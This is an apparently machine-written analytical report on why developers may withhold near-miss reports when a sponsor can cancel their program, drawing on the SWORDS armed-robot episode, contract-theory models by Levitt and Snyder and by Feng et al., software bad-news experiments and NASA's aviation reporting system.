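# How the threat of program cancellation after one incident shapes incident reporting

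## An armed robot, a near miss and the fear of losing a program

Incident reporting means telling someone else, such as a manager, a regulator, a funder or the public, that a hazardous technology has failed or nearly failed. Airlines, hospitals, armed forces and AI companies all do some of it. But the people who learn of a failure first often have the most to lose by reporting it. An operator may lose a job, and an organization may lose its project if its funder or licensing body becomes alarmed. Some developers believe that one visible failure could shut down their line of work for a decade or more, which gives them a reason not to report events that hurt nobody. Whether they act on that reason is an empirical question. People also disagree about the remedy. Some would protect those who report, some would hold developers to account in public, and some would run a protected channel alongside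 a public one.

Kevin Fahey, then the US Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, said in 2008 that after something really bad happens, "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again." He was talking about SWORDS, a small remote-controlled robot armed with a machine gun. The press misreported part of the story around that remark, and the corrected version is weaker evidence than the original seemed to be.

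### What happened to SWORDS

SWORDS stands for Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System. Foster-Miller, a small Massachusetts company, and Army engineers built it by fitting a gun mount to the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers already used in Iraq. A soldier drove it and fired its gun from a control unit hundreds of meters away. In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three went, and not until June 2007, according to Shay (2010) in *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper against arming ground robots.

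Safety concerns caused at least part of the delay. The robots occasionally spun out of control, and with a weak signal they could go as long as eight seconds without receiving an order, according to a press report that the blogger jjwiseman reproduced in *SWORDS* (2007). *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), a slide presentation that a Foster-Miller manager and an Army project officer gave at a public symposium in May 2006, describes the changes the Army had asked for. Engineers had disabled firing on the move, altered the arming sequence and added a kill switch. Two robots had each run for more than 500 hours against a requirement of 300. The slides also list lost video and radio interference, but they don't mention a robot moving without a command.

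In April 2008 Popular Mechanics reported from a robotics conference that the Army had pulled the three robots off the battlefield almost at once. Fahey had told the magazine that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Nobody was hurt, and the gun had not fired by itself. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* presented this as a comic mutiny in which the robots took aim at their own side, which Fahey is not quoted as saying.

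The withdrawal had not happened. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, a post on Wired's defense blog, Danger Room, carried an e-mail in which Fahey wrote that SWORDS was still in Iraq and that the Army would go on to expand its use of armed robots. That was true but incomplete. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an article for the trade magazine National Defense, that the robots were sitting behind sandbags in fixed positions because senior Army leaders thought them unsafe for combat missions. Quinn wondered why anyone would not "just put it on a tripod." Fahey explained at the conference that "everybody lost confidence in it" and that the Army had rushed the development under an urgent request, without thorough engineering. According to the magazine note *Gun-toting robots*, critics pointed out that someone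 could throw a blanket over the robot, and others asked why insurgents couldn't drive it away in a truck.

Foster-Miller's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, called the reports of a wandering gun "an urban legend" but in the same exchange with Danger Room described three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused one, and the company responded by doubling the wiring on every circuit. A broken solder joint caused another, and the company double-soldered everything. In the third case, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours, until the motor began to overheat and shut off and the robot slid back down. The steepest slope Dean and Zecca listed as passed was a 40 percent grade, or about 22 degrees, so this was a harsh test. Black said all three movements happened before the Army's 2006 safety certification.

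Black gave these details only after the Popular Mechanics story, though the general problem was already public through the August 2007 press report about spinning robots. The accounts are also hard to reconcile. Fahey spoke of the gun turret, but years later Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment, which doesn't fit easily with Black's dates. In a statement that Shay reprints, Duane Gotvald, an Army deputy project manager, conceded that "some technical issues still remain." Popular Mechanics pressed for more detail, but wrote in its follow-up, excerpted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, that what those issues were "remains a mystery."

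The evidence doesn't support a claim of concealment. Fahey talked about the moving gun at an open conference, and somebody at Foster-Miller recorded the three failures well enough to fix two of them on every robot. It is unknown what the company told the Army, or when, and symposium slides wouldn't normally include that information. The remark about 10 or 20 years is one official's prediction of how the Army would react to a disaster. In Magnuson's fuller account, Fahey made it while arguing that the system had to work properly before anyone relied on it. Someone who made the same prediction and feared for a program might say nothing about the next loose wire, but nothing on record suggests that Fahey did this.

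### Whether the forecast held

The prediction held up fairly well on timing. The Army had authorized 80 more SWORDS, but Foster-Miller never built them. A successor, MAARS, with a heavier gun and grenade launchers, performed as intended at a 2010 demonstration in Georgia. Yet almost a decade after the Iraq deployment, Magnuson found no armed ground robot in the US inventory and no established program to buy one.

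The Army tried again in 2019 with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, in light, medium and heavy versions. A medium prototype fired live rounds in June 2021, after which the Army deferred that version to concentrate on smaller vehicles, according to Roque's *US Army ‘defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*. In 2025 a two-star general told staff to expect a halt to the whole program, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* attributes the halt to complexity and rising cost, and the replacement was capped at $650,000 a vehicle. In 2026 ground robots gave cover fire in African Lion, a US-led exercise, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026). FW Mag's *Textron to deliver two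 RIPSAW M3 UGVs to US Marines* reported that November that the Marine Corps had bought two larger robots as testbeds. Eighteen years after Fahey spoke, it is still unclear whether any US unit has an armed ground robot as regular equipment.

The match in dates doesn't show that Fahey was right about the cause. His forecast depended on something really bad happening, and as far as is known, nothing like that did. Fahey doesn't seem to have thought the moving gun met that condition, since The Register also understood him to expect a new armed robot within a year. Money was also short before the story broke. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a Military.com post, reports that an Army spokesman blamed "limited funding" that August for holding up the 80 robots. Magnuson blames mistrust, and calls SWORDS an early example of how it can kill off a technology. Mistrust probably played some part,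 but the program was short of money, unfinished and without agreed tactics, so it could have ended even if the wire had never come loose.

Ukraine's army, by comparison, has gone the other way. It now has several thousand ground robots, some of them armed, according to Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*. One machine-gun robot held an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, as Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) recounts. People still steer most of these machines remotely, over links that jamming or terrain can break, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) expects them to matter more in support than in assault. Failures are public as well. When Ukraine sent 28 armed robots into an attack without soldiers in November 2026, Russian drones stopped them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just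 sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, judged that the loss wouldn't matter much because Ukraine was building robots by the tens of thousands. Losing robots to an enemy is different from a gun that moves by itself. Still, a country fighting an invasion can carry on after a very visible failure, and how long a failure sets a program back depends a good deal on how badly the people paying for it want it. The Pentagon has begun to follow Ukraine, though many American machines are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*.

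### The terms

In this report, the developer is the organization that builds a system and usually learns of its failures first, as Foster-Miller did. The sponsor is whoever can end the program, which for SWORDS meant the Army's leadership and the office that requests its procurement money. "Program cancellation" includes a long suspension as well as a formal end. "Incident" covers accidents, near misses and other safety failures.

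| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not | A robot's loaded gun swings toward its crew and does not fire |
| Accident | An event that did cause serious harm or damage | The gun fires and wounds a soldier |
| Under-reporting | The gap between the reportable events that happened and those that people reported | A test team sees ten uncommanded movements and reports four |
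| Immunity | A promise not to punish someone for an event that they report | An operator who admits to sending a wrong command keeps their post |
| Confidentiality | A promise not to reveal who reported, or what they reported | A safety office knows which engineer wrote in and will not tell the engineer's employer |
| De-identification | Removing from a report whatever shows which person, company or product it concerns | Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's scheme for pilots and other aviation workers, take out names before they publish a report |
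| Legal privilege | A rule that keeps safety reports or testimony out of court and disciplinary proceedings | A wounded soldier's lawyer cannot use what the crew told safety investigators |

The term "near miss" can be hard to apply. A turret that twitches with a loaded gun and people in front of it clearly counts, but an unloaded robot sliding down a test hill probably doesn't. Black's account doesn't establish whether the guns were loaded or who was nearby, so we can't tell from it how many of the three movements were near misses. In practice, the developer decides whether a movement was a near miss before anyone outside knows about it.

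Whether a company has under-reported an incident also depends on whom it owed a report. It can report a broken solder joint fully to the Army and say nothing to the press. Much of the suspicion around SWORDS comes from confusing what was reported to the Army with what was disclosed to the press.

### Two fears

Fear of cancellation is an organization's concern, distinct from an individual's fear of punishment. If a soldier operating SWORDS had seen the turret move and half suspected that their own hand had slipped on the controls, reporting it might have meant a reprimand or a mark on their record. Foster-Miller had 80 more robots in prospect, and its managers could have worried about that order without expecting anyone to blame them.

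The usual protections for people who report incidents address personal fear, not the fear of losing a program. Immunity would have let the soldier speak freely, but it would not have protected the order, since the Army can lose confidence in a robot without punishing anyone. Confidentiality helps the company only if it covers the content of the report as well as the reporter's name, and a sponsor who doesn't get the content can't act on the danger. De-identification works when there are many similar operators. An anonymous report from one of hundreds of airline crews reveals little, but with three armed robots in Iraq and one manufacturer, any report about one of them would have identified the program even with the names removed.

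An organization's fear of losing a program can become an employee's fear too. An engineer whose salary depends on the program has a personal stake in its survival, and a manager who dreads cancellation can make life unpleasant for whoever brings bad news. But an engineer with nothing to fear personally may still write a frank report that a worried executive then keeps from the sponsor. A reporting scheme could therefore get employees to speak up within the company and still leave the sponsor uninformed.

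### How anyone can tell that reports are missing

An unreported event leaves no report to count, so researchers have to come at it indirectly. There are three main ways to do this.

The best check on incident reporting is an independent record, one that exists whether or not anyone chose to report. Radar can log every time two aircraft pass too close, and an investigator can compare that log with what pilots and controllers reported. In hospitals, reviewers can read through patient records for errors and compare them with the staff's own reports. For a robot like SWORDS, an automatic log of commands sent and motors turned would provide this record, since it would show any movement without a matching command.

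Suppose reviewers find 100 medication errors in a hospital's records, staff reported 40, and 20 errors appear on both lists. Staff then reported one in five of the errors that reviewers found. If they reported the same proportion of the errors that reviewers missed, there were about 200 errors in all (40 × 100 ÷ 20). This estimate assumes that whether an error is on one list is unrelated to whether it is on the other. But a nurse who keeps an error out of the reporting system may well keep it out of the patient's record too. Hidden errors then tend to be missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Any independent count can miss events in a similar way. Radar, for example, measures distance and would miss a confused crew that stayed clear of other traffic.

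A jump in reports after a rule change is weaker evidence. If an agency promises immunity and reports triple within a month, while people fly or operate as much as before, the most likely explanation is that they had been withholding events they now feel safe to report. The jump could also come from publicity for the scheme, an easier form, a wider definition of what counts, or a rush of trivial reports from people who want immunity just in case. A comparison group whose rules stayed the same helps to rule these out. Even then, the jump shows only how many reports the change brought in, not how many events people still keep to themselves. It is also evidence only about the fear that the rule addresses, which for a promise of immunity is fear of punishment. To learn about fear of cancellation, researchers would need a sponsor to promise credibly not to end a program over a reported near miss,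 and then see how reporting changed.

The remaining way to learn what a developer knew and had not passed on is through later exposure by a lawsuit, a leak, an opened archive or a reporter's question. These cases prove that concealment happens, and they can be very informative about motive because they sometimes include the memo in which somebody gives the reason for keeping quiet.

Exposed cases cannot show how often people hide incidents, because nobody knows the chance that a hidden incident comes to light. Six exposures are about what one would expect from six hidden incidents if all of them come to light, from 60 if one in ten does, and from 600 if one in a hundred does. Calculating a rate also requires the number of incidents that people did report. Sixty hidden near misses would be a tiny share of the total if people reported 60,000 others, but most of the total if they reported only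 20.

Exposed cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators search old files after a disaster, so the near misses they find mostly came before one, while hidden near misses that led to nothing tend to stay hidden. Uneven scrutiny also biases comparisons between programs that feared cancellation and programs that didn't. A controversial program draws more journalists and lawyers, so more of its secrets would be exposed even if its staff were no more secretive than anyone else's. A lack of exposed cases is just as easy to misread. No hidden SWORDS accident has come to light in 18 years, which could mean that there were none or that nobody with access ever looked.

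## Why a sponsor who can cancel may hear less bad news

Hidden incidents are hard to count, so it helps to work out when a developer would have reason to hide one. Suppose a developer cares only about keeping its program alive, and its test crew has just had a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Let r be the chance that reporting the near miss ends the program. Let s be the chance that silence ends it, either because the same fault later causes an accident or because somebody exposes the cover-up. If the program is worth V to the developer, the expected loss is rV from reporting and sV from silence, so the developer does better by staying silent when r is greater than s.

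V is on both sides of the comparison, so it drops out. A developer with 20 years of work at stake faces the same choice as one with two. The fear behind Fahey's remark about SWORDS, that an accident would end the program, is a claim about s. Taken alone, it is a reason to report, as long as reporting makes the accident less likely. The developer gains from hiding a near miss only if it expects the sponsor to cancel over near misses too.

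Suppose the fault has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident if nobody reports it, and an accident would certainly end the program. If no accident happens, there is still a 5 percent chance that a leak ends it. Then s, the chance of cancellation if the developer stays silent, is 14.5 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). The developer will report the fault to a sponsor who cancels after 5 percent of reported near misses, but not to one who cancels after 25 percent. If the sponsor became more forgiving of accidents, so that only half of them ended the program, s would fall to 9.5 percent. Leniency about accidents, without the same leniency about near misses, therefore makes silence more attractive to developers.

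A reported fault can still cause an accident if the repair fails, so r has to include that risk. The developer may also be able to repair the fault without reporting it. If a quiet repair cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent, s falls to about 6 percent, and a sponsor who cancels after one report in ten will not hear about the fault. The repair makes that machine safer, but nobody else who uses the same part learns about the problem. V drops out of the comparison only when reporting and staying silent can lead to the same loss. If a reported near miss would mean a year's suspension and an accident would close the whole field for decades, the larger loss from an accident is a further reason to report.

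The developer doesn't know r or s and has to guess. It may well guess that a sponsor who would panic over an accident would also panic over a near miss. That guess, which may be wrong, is probably the most likely way for fear of an accident to keep the developer silent.

Timing favors silence because the drawbacks of reporting are immediate, while the accident may be years away and may happen under somebody else. A program manager who expects a 40 percent chance of still being in the job by then might count only 40 percent of s, which lowers the 14.5 percent figure to 5.8 percent. That manager would keep quiet even with a sponsor who cancels after one report in 15, although the organization would do better to report. The program also keeps its funding until the accident, so even an owner who plans to stay can gain from delay.

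All of this takes r as given, but the sponsor largely decides it. A sponsor could try to set r to zero by promising never to cancel over a report. But sponsors want bad news partly so they can stop bad projects.

### What a warning costs

In *Is no news bad news?*, the economists Levitt and Snyder (1997) model this difficulty. A sponsor hires a developer and announces what it will pay in each case. The developer chooses high or low effort, unseen by the sponsor. Partway through, the developer privately learns x, the chance that the project will succeed. High effort makes a high x more likely. The developer reports a value of x, truthfully or not, and the sponsor decides whether to cancel. If the project continues, everyone eventually sees whether it succeeded, and the sponsor pays the agreed amount. A canceled project earns and loses nothing, apart from any pay the sponsor has agreed to.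 Pay cannot go below some minimum, so the sponsor cannot simply fine the developer for failing.

If the sponsor never cancels, the best contract pays a bonus for success and the minimum for failure, whatever the developer reported. Since the report doesn't affect pay, the developer gains nothing by lying. The sponsor can still use a warning, for example by licensing a rival technology as a backup. The original project runs to its end, so the bonus still rewards effort and the sponsor pays nothing extra for the warning. Levitt and Snyder call this kind of response noninterventionist.

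A developer who learns that x is 0.2 still has a one-in-five chance of earning the bonus if it keeps quiet, so it won't warn the sponsor if a warning leads to cancellation with no pay. To hear bad news, the sponsor has to pay at least as much for a warning as the developer could expect to earn by keeping quiet.

Paying a developer to report bad news weakens the incentive to work hard, because a developer who slacks off is more likely to end up with a poor project and can collect money for admitting it. The sponsor can't tell bad luck from laziness, and canceling the project removes the best evidence, which is whether it would have succeeded. The sponsor therefore has to raise the bonus for success to keep effort high. A higher bonus makes silence more tempting, so the payment for bad news has to rise too. The resulting contract pays the most for success, less for honest bad news, and the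 minimum for a failure that came without warning.

### A worked example

The paper's formulas can be used to quantify this. The numbers here are only an illustration, and the amounts could be in millions of dollars. Success earns the sponsor 30 and failure loses it 30, so a project is worth continuing, before pay, only if x is above 0.5. Under low effort, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its average is one half. Under high effort, the chance that x falls below any given value is the square of that value, so x falls below 0.5 only a quarter of the time, and its average is two thirds. High effort costs the developer 0.6 more than low effort, and minimum pay is 0.

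If the sponsor ignores warnings, it must pay a success bonus of 3.6 to induce high effort. High effort raises the chance of success by one sixth, and one sixth of 3.6 is 0.6, which is what the effort costs. The project brings in 10 on average (two thirds of 30, minus one third of 30), and the expected bonus is 2.4, which leaves the sponsor with 7.6.

If the sponsor cancels every losing project, meaning every one with x below 0.5, the developer will be honest only if the payment for bad news equals what it could expect from silence at x = 0.5, which is half the bonus. With the bonus still at 3.6, bad news pays 1.8. A hard-working developer can then expect to earn 2.55 and a lazy one 2.25. The difference has shrunk to 0.3, which doesn't cover the 0.6 that hard work costs. To restore it, the sponsor has to double both payments, to 7.2 for success and 3.6 for honest bad news. Cancellation raises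 the average return from 10 to 12.5 by avoiding losses, but expected pay rises from 2.4 to 5.1. The sponsor nets 7.4, slightly less than if it had ignored the warnings.

The sponsor does better by canceling less. The best single cutoff is about 0.34. The sponsor cancels projects below that cutoff and lets those between 0.34 and 0.5 run, although it expects to lose money on them. With a lower cutoff, the sponsor pays less for bad news and ties pay more closely to effort. Compared with canceling every losing project, the sponsor gives up about 0.6 in returns and saves almost 1.8 in pay.

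| What the sponsor does | Pay for success | Pay for honest bad news | Sponsor's average net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores warnings | 3.6 | None | 7.6 |
| Cancels every losing project (x below 0.5) | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Commits to cancel only when x is below about 0.34 | 4.9 | 1.7 | About 8.55 |
| Pays the minimum whatever happens, accepts low effort and cancels every losing project | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

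In the last row, the developer has no stake in the answer, so it has no reason to lie. The sponsor doesn't have to pay for warnings, but it gets less effort from the developer.

If a developer earns nothing for honestly reporting bad news but still earns a bonus for success, the sponsor gets no warnings. Even a developer with x at 0.05 prefers a small chance of a bonus to certain cancellation without pay. This is the model's clearest implication for a program whose sponsor treats bad news as grounds for stopping work and offers nothing in return.

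Everything in the third row depends on the sponsor keeping its promise. Suppose it has promised to cancel only below 0.34 and the developer truthfully reports 0.4. Continuing will cost the sponsor about 8 on average, while canceling will cost only the 1.7 it owes for the honest report. The promise was worth making before the developer chose how hard to work, but once the work is done, breaking it saves the sponsor more than 6. A developer who expects this won't report 0.4. In the version of the model without commitment, the sponsor can get only warnings that are consistent with canceling every losing project. That nets 7.4 in this example, so the sponsor does better by arranging not to receive warnings, which nets 7.6.

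Levitt and Snyder suggest some ways to make the promise credible. A company can move a team off site and give it its own budget, or a boss can have too many other projects to interfere with this one. The sponsor can also let the developer decide whether to cancel. With payments of 4.9 and 1.7, the developer would cancel exactly when x fell below 0.34, because the certain 1.7 is then worth more than the gamble. But they accept that some sponsors cannot give up the power to cancel. One example is a legislature that votes on a budget every year.

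The developer in this model cares only about pay and effort. Real developers often also want the program to survive, because survival brings follow-on orders and jobs. The more they want this, the more the sponsor must pay for honest reports. If the developer in the example gains an extra 2 from any project that runs to its end, whether it succeeds or fails, the sponsor must pay 2 more for bad news to get the same honest reports. A sponsor who cancels every losing project makes this extra payment a quarter of the time, so its net falls from 7.4 to 6.9, while a sponsor who ignores warnings still gets 7.6.

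### How well this fits near misses

The model explains silence about failing projects better than silence about near misses in sound ones, because it concerns forecasts of success and a near miss may barely change the forecast. A robot whose gun swings the wrong way once may still be very likely to work in the end. Learning of the incident might lower the sponsor's estimate of x from 0.8 to 0.75, still far above any cutoff in the example. Levitt and Snyder prove that the sponsor never gains by canceling a project it expects to be profitable. A sponsor who behaved as the model assumes would therefore almost never cancel over one near miss, so r would be close to zero and developers would have little to fear. If developers do fear cancellation, they must expect the sponsor to overreact, give in to politicians or the press, or read the near miss as a sign of something much worse.

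In the model, a sponsor that promises to repair and never to cancel still doesn't quite get near-miss reports free. Warnings are free only when the sponsor's response doesn't affect the outcome, and Levitt and Snyder count extra resources, or even a well-timed phone call, as interventions that can blur the link between effort and result. Repairs clearly change the outcome, but they also leave the project running, so some evidence about the developer's work survives and the developer keeps its chance of a bonus. Hearing about a fault should therefore cost the sponsor less when it usually repairs rather than cancels, although the example doesn't quantify the difference.

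More seriously, the model leaves out harm to other people. It counts only the sponsor's loss of 30. Suppose each failure also does 20 worth of damage to bystanders. Counting that damage, a project is worth continuing only if x is above 0.625 (50 ÷ 80), but the sponsor's best promise is still to continue any project with x above 0.34. Sparing a losing project is a sensible way to encourage honesty when the sponsor is risking its own money. When a failure could kill somebody who never agreed to the arrangement, a promise to continue needs a much stronger justification, and the added candor has to prevent more harm than the spared projects cause.

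There is also no independent way to catch a silent developer before the project ends. Levitt and Snyder note that monitoring can substitute for paying people to speak. In their example, an employer can easily watch a bank teller, but watching research and development is hard. Monitoring raises s in the earlier comparison, so it can make honesty worthwhile even for a developer who expects a harsh reception.

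Nobody has tested the model directly. Levitt and Snyder say they lacked systematic data, and they offer anecdotes that fit the model. Independent auditors can deliver bad news because they had no hand in causing it, though an auditor who later discovers a mistake in the audit has a reason to hide it. Airline pilots report problems with an aircraft because they will be on board, and Levitt and Snyder suggest that an airline worried about a mechanic's candor could put the mechanic on the flight. These examples support the idea that people speak up when they have little to lose by it or when they share the danger, but they don't measure how much silence the threat of cancellation causes.

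### When a setback has to come out

In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reach a less gloomy result with a more recent model. They study a contractor who runs into repeated setbacks that the sponsor cannot see. One case that prompted the work was an FBI case-file system that the bureau abandoned in 2005 after spending $170 million.

Suppose a project needs 12 months of unbroken work and each setback wipes out all progress. If setbacks arrive at random, once a year on average while work is under way, the project takes about 21 months on average. The sponsor pays the running costs and can check only whether a finished product arrives. The contractor can keep some of the money instead of working, then explain the lost time by inventing a setback or by reporting a real one late.

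In the best contract, which a 2022 version of the same paper sets out in full, the sponsor gives the contractor a soft deadline and a bonus for finishing early. Suppose the deadline is 18 months. If the contractor reports a setback after four months, 14 months remain, which is enough to start again, and the sponsor does nothing. If the report comes after nine months, the nine that remain are too few to finish, so the sponsor holds a lottery. With probability 9/12 it resets the clock to 12 months, and otherwise it cancels and pays nothing. With three months left, the chance of an extension would be 3/12.

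The lottery, which cancels projects at random, avoids two problems. Under a fixed deadline, a contractor who suffered a late setback would have no hope of finishing and every reason to pocket the remaining money. If the sponsor always granted an extension, the contractor could report setbacks forever and never work. The drawback is that the lottery sometimes cancels a project that was worth finishing, and sometimes lets one run far over schedule before cancelling it anyway.

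In this setting, finishing the project is always worthwhile, so after a late setback the sponsor would rather extend it than cancel. The sponsor therefore has to commit to being harsh, whereas Levitt and Snyder's sponsor has to commit to being lenient. Which commitment a real sponsor needs depends on whether the bad news means that the project is delayed or that it is no good. The 2022 paper covers a case closer to the second, in which some setbacks are dead ends that no amount of work can fix. The sponsor should then pay the contractor for admitting a dead end, in proportion to the time left. So in both models, the sponsor pays for an honest report that the project should stop.

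The contractor in the lottery reports a setback despite a real risk of cancellation because a setback can't stay hidden. Feng and colleagues point out in their 2021 draft that a contractor who never reports one will lose the job when the finished product fails to arrive on time. This fits the simple comparison of r and s. In effect s is close to 1, so the sponsor can make r quite high and still hear the truth. A near miss doesn't cause a delay that would expose it. The robot arrives on time, works when delivered, and may never misbehave again. So the threat that makes contractors report delays is mostly missing for near misses, unless someone creates it through logs, inspections or a penalty for concealment.

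What gets reported also depends on who sets the terms. Feng's sponsor designs the contract, but in Senkov (2022), *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, a startup that wants its funding to last as long as possible decides in advance what it will tell its investor. The project has two stages, and the investor profits only if both are complete before a final deadline. If the project initially looks very promising, the startup commits to announcing only that the work is finished, and the investor funds it anyway. If the project looks less promising, that isn't enough to attract funding, so the startup also agrees to admit by an interim date if it has not completed the first stage. It sets that date as late as it can.

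This suggests that a sponsor has the most leverage before it commits any money, and that an enthusiastic sponsor may never ask for bad news. An eager funder is also less likely to cancel, so the r and s comparison would predict more candor from its developers. Both can be true, because the developer has less to fear from a report but no obligation to make one. Senkov assumes that the startup keeps whatever reporting promise it makes, which is generous when the report could end its funding.

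Pay can also counteract the wish to keep a project going. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, studies an expert who knows more about the project than the firm does and wants to stay employed. The best contract has a deadline and incentive payments that shrink as it approaches, which gives the expert less to gain from prolonging the project.

### Experiments with troubled software projects

These models assume that people weigh costs and benefits coolly. Experiments on software projects give some idea of what people say they would do. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes one of the more relevant experiments, because its scenario resembles a near miss in which someone finds a dangerous bug before the software has hurt anybody.

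Park recruited 159 undergraduates at an American university and used the answers of 155. On average, they were about 23 years old and had two and a half years of work experience. Each student read a short scenario in which they were on a team whose project was due to go into operation within a week, and the team had found a serious bug. For some students, the software managed people's savings, and the bug would put all of a client's wealth into penny stocks and bankrupt them. For the others, it controlled radiation treatment, and the bug would give patients a lethal dose. Park also varied whether the bug would affect 99 percent of users or one in a billion. All the students learned that they would face no personal liability. They then rated how likely they were to report the bug, from 1 to 7.

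When the bug would affect almost everyone, willingness to report averaged 6.3 for the radiation software and 5.9 for the financial software. When it would affect one person in a billion, the averages fell to 5.1 and 4.7, and answers varied more. The number of people at risk strongly affected how serious the students thought a failure would be, but the type of harm made no significant difference. Students who thought the failure more serious were more inclined to think somebody ought to report it. Those who thought so were more likely to see reporting as their own responsibility, and students who saw it that way were more willing to report. Students who rated themselves as more moral were also somewhat more willing, but general talkativeness made no significant difference.

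Most students said they would probably report even a bug with a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting anyone. This is encouraging, but the answer was easy to give because they had no salary to lose and Park had removed the threat of liability. The experiment did not vary whether a report would end the project, so it doesn't measure how people respond to r. It does suggest that people are more willing to leave small risks unreported than large ones, which matters for near misses because each one can look like a small risk on its own.

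Two other conditions match the factors in the models more closely. The organization's climate, meaning whether it tends to reward or punish people who bring bad news, corresponds roughly to the personal consequences of reporting. Information asymmetry, meaning how easily someone can keep the news hidden over time, corresponds roughly to the risk of exposure. Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting bad news about software projects*, treat both as known influences and compare their effects in an individualistic and a collectivistic culture. Park cites an earlier role-playing experiment whose model, built around the same two conditions, explained 38 percent of the variation in willingness to report, which is respectable for a study of this kind but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The punishment considered in this research is also personal rather than the loss of the program.

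Blame and timing seem to matter too. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that employees may be more willing to tell their managers about a problem when an outside vendor is at fault and can't hide the problem completely. Levitt and Snyder make the same point in their remark about auditors, that bad news is easier to deliver when someone else caused it. The 2008 results also suggest that people report a defect more readily when little time is left to fix it before its effects are felt. This fits the argument about delay, since people can't easily leave a harm to a successor if it is due next week.

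Evidence from workplaces points the same way, though less precisely. Carrier Management (2014), a trade publication for insurance executives, published a summary of 14 studies of how people report on software projects. Many employees put a positive spin on what they told senior managers, mainly because they had less power, but also because of career ambitions and cultural background. A developer also has less power than a sponsor, but these findings don't distinguish the fear of losing a project from the ordinary wish to please the boss.

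At least one of the experimental findings reversed in a later study. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated almost exactly an experiment that Smith and colleagues had published in 2001. In both experiments, people who thought that somebody ought to report bad news felt more responsible for reporting it, though in the repeat this held only for reports inside the organization. People who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command in the original, but more reluctant in the repeat. Seeing the project as riskier also did not reliably make people think that its status ought to be reported. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and new laws in the years between may have changed how people respond. It would be unwise to rely on any single number from this literature.

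How far bad news travels may matter more than whether anyone speaks up. In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnkovic (2012) asked a small group of postgraduate students, most with work experience, about a critical software problem. The students were very likely to tell their immediate supervisor but undecided about taking it further.

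## The case for protecting those who report

People who want to protect reporters point out that investigators can usually establish what happened to a crashed airliner but have more trouble explaining why the crew did what it did. William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who ran NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from 1980 to 1996, gave three reasons for this in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Accidents are rare, the pilots are often dead, and those who survive may face enormous lawsuits, which gives them good reason not to admit a mistake.

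After a near miss, the crew is alive to describe what happened, nobody has an injury to sue over, and similar events are common enough to form a pattern. The crew also knows things that no flight recorder stores, such as what they thought an instruction meant. Their reports could therefore reveal a hazard before it causes an accident that kills many people.

The argument is that people involved in an incident won't describe it if doing so can cost them their license. Aviation has had incident reporting schemes since the early 1940s, and Reynard blames their poor results mainly on people's reluctance to confess errors to an authority that could punish them. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for such systems, proposes asking the people involved, keeping their names confidential and shielding them from discipline.

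The last premise is a judgment about value. Suspending a pilot punishes one mistake and may deter a few others, while a frank account of how the mistake happened could stop many crews from repeating it. Protecting those who report may also prevent fewer punishments than it seems to, because the authorities would never have heard about many of these mistakes without the reports. That reasoning is weaker when a controller or a radar record would have exposed the violation anyway. Supporters usually favor what safety specialists call a just culture, which spares honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations.

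### Two flights into Dulles

The standard example is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The Boeing 727 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington National Airport but diverted to Dulles because of crosswinds. The accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, describes how the crew misread an instruction from air traffic control. A controller told them they were "cleared for the approach" when they were still about 44 nautical miles from the radio beacon they were following. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill, which was missing from the side view on the approach chart. The captain noticed a higher minimum of 3,400 feet elsewhere on the chart, discussed it with the crew and again decided that 1,800 was allowed. The plane hit a Virginia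 mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night. They narrowly missed the mountain and realized what they had done only after landing. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous program that United had recently set up, and the airline warned its own pilots. The NTSB praised the program but regretted that the near miss had not been open to "uninhibited reporting," which might have spread the warning further.

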